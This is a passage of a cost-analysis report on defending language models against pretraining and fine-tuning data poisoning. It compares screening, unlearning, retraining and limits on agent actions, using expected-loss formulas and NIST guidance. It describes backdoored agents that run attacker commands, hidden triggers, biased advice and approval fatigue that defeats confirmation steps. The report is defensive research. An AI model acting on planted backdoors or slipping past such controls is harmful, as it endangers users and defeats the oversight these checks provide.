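A screen only reads the text, so it needs about two operations per parameter for each token. A classifier with 100 million parameters would use about $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations to read the same 260 billion tokens once, or 0.26% of the training computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed the unlearning methods they tested up to 10% of the original training computation. Here that would be $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 39 times as many as the screen uses. They describe that budget as quite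 generous and say practical methods should need far less.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that a developer rents A100 processors at \$1.50 an hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed. Under these assumptions, training the 13-billion-parameter model would cost about \$68,000, the unlearning budget about \$6,800 and the screen about \$175. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume newer processors, hourly prices of \$1.50 to \$3.00 and 15% to 35% of peak speed. With those figures, the training run would cost between about \$24,000 and \$114,000.

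If the screen has $s$ parameters and the model has $N$, one pass over the training text costs this share of training:

$$\frac{2s}{6N} = \frac{s}{3N}$$

The share that a judge adds to the training cost doesn't depend on the amount of text, and it falls as the model being trained grows. Developers can't simply use a more capable judge on everything. An 8-billion-parameter judge would add about 21% to the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model, which is twice the unlearning budget. Draganov and colleagues also found that even a well-informed judge missed nearly all of their fluent poison.

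### Costs that the sum leaves out

The screen has to read more text than the model trains on. The Olmo 3 team's pool of cleaned text was about one and a half times the size of its training mix, so screening the whole pool would raise the screen's share of training compute from 0.26% to about 0.39%. Screening before the ordinary filters would take much more compute. In Graf and colleagues' test of a similar pipeline, only 5.5% of extracted pages passed those filters. A screen placed ahead of them would read about 18 times as many pages and use nearly 5% as much compute as training, if the discarded pages are about as long as the others.

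Building a filter also takes computation. O'Brien and colleagues spent about 70% of the computation for their biology filter on having large models write and label examples and on training the classifier. Applying the finished filter took about 0.25% of the computation used to train the model. A developer can reuse such a filter on later models, though a filter for poison would probably need more frequent updates because attackers can change their methods.

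Screening also discards clean data. O'Brien and colleagues tested settings that removed between about 1% and 9% of documents. A developer with plenty of spare English text can easily replace them, but one working in a language with little text online may have no replacements.

Staff are another large expense. In an older study, the research organisation Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models to research staff and 47% to 67% to hardware. Tracing a suspected backdoor is also mostly staff work, so computing costs alone could be much lower than the full cost of a repair.

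Retraining a model can take longer than an estimate based on normal training speed. At the normal speed Ettinger and colleagues report for their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the main pretraining stage would have taken about 780,000 processor-hours. It took about 977,000, a quarter more, partly because of crashes. Post-training also took longer because the team had to try several settings at each stage to find what suited the new base model. A laboratory that retrains could start with its old settings, but it would still have to repeat the training and the tests. It would also lose later improvements to the model. After the first release, the Olmo 3 team ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, which would cost about \$226,000 at the \$2 per processor-hour it uses for its own estimate.

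Published costs for full training runs vary widely. Ettinger and colleagues put Olmo 3 at \$2.75 million and cite \$5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a larger model. According to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

Even so, retraining a model costs much less than developing it did. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about \$500 million out of \$5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A developer that already has a working recipe doesn't need to repeat the experiments. But if a poisoned model generated some of the synthetic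 data, the developer may have to replace that data.

### Expected loss

A developer pays for prevention on every training run, but pays for repair only if poison takes effect and someone detects it. If nobody does, the developer and its users bear the full harm. Let $p$ be the chance that a training run produces a poisoned model, $d$ the chance that the developer detects the problem before it causes harm, $R$ the cost of repair and $H$ the average harm from a case that nobody detects. Without prevention, the expected loss per run is

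$$p\,\big[dR + (1-d)H\big]$$

Prevention costs $C$ and reduces the chance of a poisoned model by a fraction $e$, so the expected loss becomes

$$C + (1-e)\,p\,\big[dR + (1-d)H\big]$$

Suppose a laboratory faces a 1% chance of poisoning. Prevention costs \$100,000 and halves that chance, retraining costs \$3 million, and an undetected backdoor causes \$100 million of harm. These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out the cost of testing because the laboratory tests its models under either policy.

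| Detection rate | Expected loss without prevention | Expected loss with prevention | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | \$1,000,000 | \$600,000 | Prevention |
| 50% | \$515,000 | \$358,000 | Prevention |
| 82% | \$205,000 | \$202,000 | About equal |
| 88% | \$146,000 | \$173,000 | Repair only |
| 99% | \$40,000 | \$120,000 | Repair only |

The two policies cost the same when the detection rate is

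$$d^{*} = \frac{H - C/(ep)}{H - R}$$

With these numbers, $d^{*}$ is about 82%. Microsoft's scanner has an 88% detection rate, which would be just enough to make prevention a poor investment, but that rate was measured on backdoors inserted by fine-tuning. Nobody has measured the rate for backdoors that entered through a web crawl and survived post-training, so a laboratory has no good reason to assume its own rate is above 82%.

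The chance of poisoning is even less certain, because there is no confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a language model through its pretraining data. If the true chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, spending \$100,000 to halve it doesn't pay for itself at any detection rate. A \$10,000 measure with the same effect would still pay for itself at detection rates up to about 82%. This favours cheap controls, such as checking hashes, which are worthwhile even if attacks are rare.

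It is also easy to overestimate $e$, because a screen that catches half of the poisoned records does not prevent the backdoor if the other half is enough to plant it.

In this example, better detection saves far more than cheaper repair. Without prevention, raising the detection rate from 50% to 60% saves \$97,000 per run. Cutting the repair cost from \$3 million to \$300,000, as an unlearning method with a 10% budget might do, saves only \$13,500, because most of the expected loss comes from undetected backdoors, which are never repaired.

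A cheap repair can also cost more in the end if it fails without anyone noticing. Suppose that unlearning costs a tenth as much as retraining and leaves a working backdoor undetected in a fraction $f$ of cases. It is the cheaper choice only if

$$f < \frac{0.9R}{H}$$

The limit is 2.7% for the laboratory in the example, but 27% for a model that costs \$300 million to retrain and could cause \$1 billion of harm. Approximate repair therefore makes more sense for the most expensive models. A developer that knows the trigger can reduce the risk by trying unlearning first, testing the result on many prompts and retraining if the backdoor is still there.

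### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

Reducing the harm itself also reduces the expected loss. Hu and colleagues point out that a backdoored agent eventually has to run a particular command, whatever the trigger is, and software outside the model can check commands before they run.

A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the user's machine. Under least privilege, the agent can access only the files, accounts and tools its task requires. An allow-list restricts it to approved commands or web addresses, and a confirmation step requires the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky. A separate classifier can also screen each action.

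These controls don't require anyone to know the trigger. That is a large advantage against Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor, which responded to a kind of file path that users might type themselves. Filtering such paths out of requests would make the agent much less useful. The planted command fetched a script from an address the attacker controlled, and the attacker could replace the script at any time. Inspecting the script once would therefore have offered little protection, but a rule allowing the agent to contact only approved addresses would have blocked the download.

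Permission rules can't stop an agent from misusing its legitimate access. An agent that handles a company's email may need to read confidential messages and send replies, which is enough to leak them. Hu and colleagues also suggest that a coding agent could add subtle security flaws to the programs it edits. An allow-list would permit these changes because editing programs is the agent's job, and only a careful code review might catch them. No one yet knows whether pretraining poison could plant such a flexible behaviour. Requiring human confirmation can also fail, because people who must approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them.

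Biased advice is the hardest case because it involves no forbidden command and may look reasonable to the reader. A chatbot might, for example, always recommend one brand of printer. A user can ask another developer's model the same question, but both models may have learned from the same web pages. For important decisions, asking the model for evidence that a person can check independently is safer.

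### Data origin first, or later checks first

The best argument for starting with provenance controls is that they protect against every attacker's aim in the table without anyone having to guess the trigger or the planted behaviour. They can keep out a bias that no sandbox would catch. They also make the defender less dependent on post-training, testing and unlearning, each of which can leave a backdoor in place. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

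A laboratory that prevents poisoning also protects everyone who builds on its model. The expected-loss sum above includes only the harm to the developer and its own users, but a popular open model may end up in thousands of products made by other companies. A laboratory that ignores the harm to those companies will spend too little on prevention, even if its calculation is otherwise correct.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee clean web data. Hu and colleagues also accept this, and consider monitoring an agent's actions a more practical defence. A filter would need nearly perfect recall to stop even a simple backdoor, and Draganov and colleagues' poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. Data controls also can't stop someone who edits a model's weights directly.

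Later checks also protect against problems other than poisoning. A sandbox limits the damage from an agent's mistakes and from malicious instructions on a web page it visits, so a company may want one even if it thinks poisoning is unlikely. Only part of the sandbox's cost then belongs in the comparison with prevention.

Later checks make more sense for web text and harmful commands, because the developer can't vouch for the pages but can control what the agent executes. For a purchased fine-tuning dataset, it makes more sense to check where the data came from. The buyer can identify the supplier, and the audits that Draganov and colleagues tried became much less reliable when a planted bias depended on a trigger. The researchers recommend combining records of origin, audits of whole datasets and tests of the finished model.

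### NIST's advice

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, lists measures against each type of attack and describes their limits, but it doesn't compare the costs of prevention and repair.

For attacks that degrade the whole model, NIST says developers may prefer to prevent the damage during training rather than detect it afterwards. One method tests each record and drops it if adding it makes the model less accurate. Others reduce the influence of records with unusually large errors. These methods work better against crude sabotage than against backdoors, which can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. NIST adds that once developers have cleaned a dataset, they can protect it with integrity checks.

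For attacks on chosen inputs, NIST suggests access controls, data validation, records of origin and integrity checks. It also mentions differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. In its strictest form, adding $k$ poisoned records can multiply the chance of any particular outcome by at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With 250 poisoned records and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the chance could rise about twelvefold, which may be tolerable if it was tiny to begin with. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the limit is too high to mean anything. Stronger protection requires more noise in training, and NIST warns that such models may be less accurate.

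NIST's advice on backdoors covers both prevention and repair: screening data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting the model and then pruning or retraining it, and combining many models to guarantee an answer. NIST cautions that one detection method requires first training thousands of example models. It also describes tracing a discovered attack back to the responsible records as a further layer of defence.

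For generative models, NIST suggests checking hashes, treating models as untrusted components, looking for backdoors in a model's internal workings, and detecting triggers while the model is in use. It acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

This advice is sensible whichever side of the argument one takes. But the taxonomy predates the experiments on near-constant poison doses and Hu and colleagues' work on agents. Those results give developers more reason to follow the taxonomy's advice about untrusted components and less reason to rely on screening.

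### Recommendations for the three defenders

A laboratory that pretrains on web data should begin with cheap measures that don't require guessing about the attacker. It should verify hashes where they exist, log the source of every record and save a checkpoint at the end of each training stage.

It should then screen its later training data more thoroughly than the main crawl. A judge with 8 billion parameters could read a 100-billion-token mid-training mix like Olmo 3's with about 0.15% of the computation used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The same judge would need about 8% to read the full pretraining text.

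The laboratory should also measure its own detection rate by planting several kinds of harmless backdoor in test models and asking a separate team to find them. A low rate would justify spending more on prevention. If the laboratory finds a real backdoor, it should retrain from the last clean checkpoint whenever it can afford to, and use unlearning or tighter limits on the model's actions in the meantime.

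A company that fine-tunes on an outside dataset should buy from suppliers it can identify and avoid taking most of the data from any one of them. It should keep the original base model and record which supplier provided each example. If one supplier's data looks suspicious, the company can drop it and fine-tune again. At the A100 price above, training an 8-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens costs about \$8 in computing. Testing the new model will cost far more, so the company has little reason to attempt unlearning. The base model may still contain a backdoor, a risk the company faces in the same way as any other downloader.

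Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't screen or correct its training data, but they can choose a publisher with a good record, verify the file and run a scanner. If the scanner flags the model, switching to another is often easier than repairing it. Repair is more worthwhile when no good substitute exists, but the user should test for the suspected backdoor and check the model's general ability afterwards.

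Someone who downloads a model to run as an agent should probably spend first on limiting what the agent can do. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that would cause \$2 million of harm, an expected loss of \$20,000. A scanner that catches half of such backdoors reduces the expected loss to \$10,000, ignoring the cost of switching models. Restrictions that prevent 90% of the harm reduce it to \$2,000, and using both reduces it to \$1,000. If the model only gives advice, the restrictions prevent almost no harm, so the expected loss with both measures is still about \$10,000, and the money for restrictions is better spent on checking the advice.
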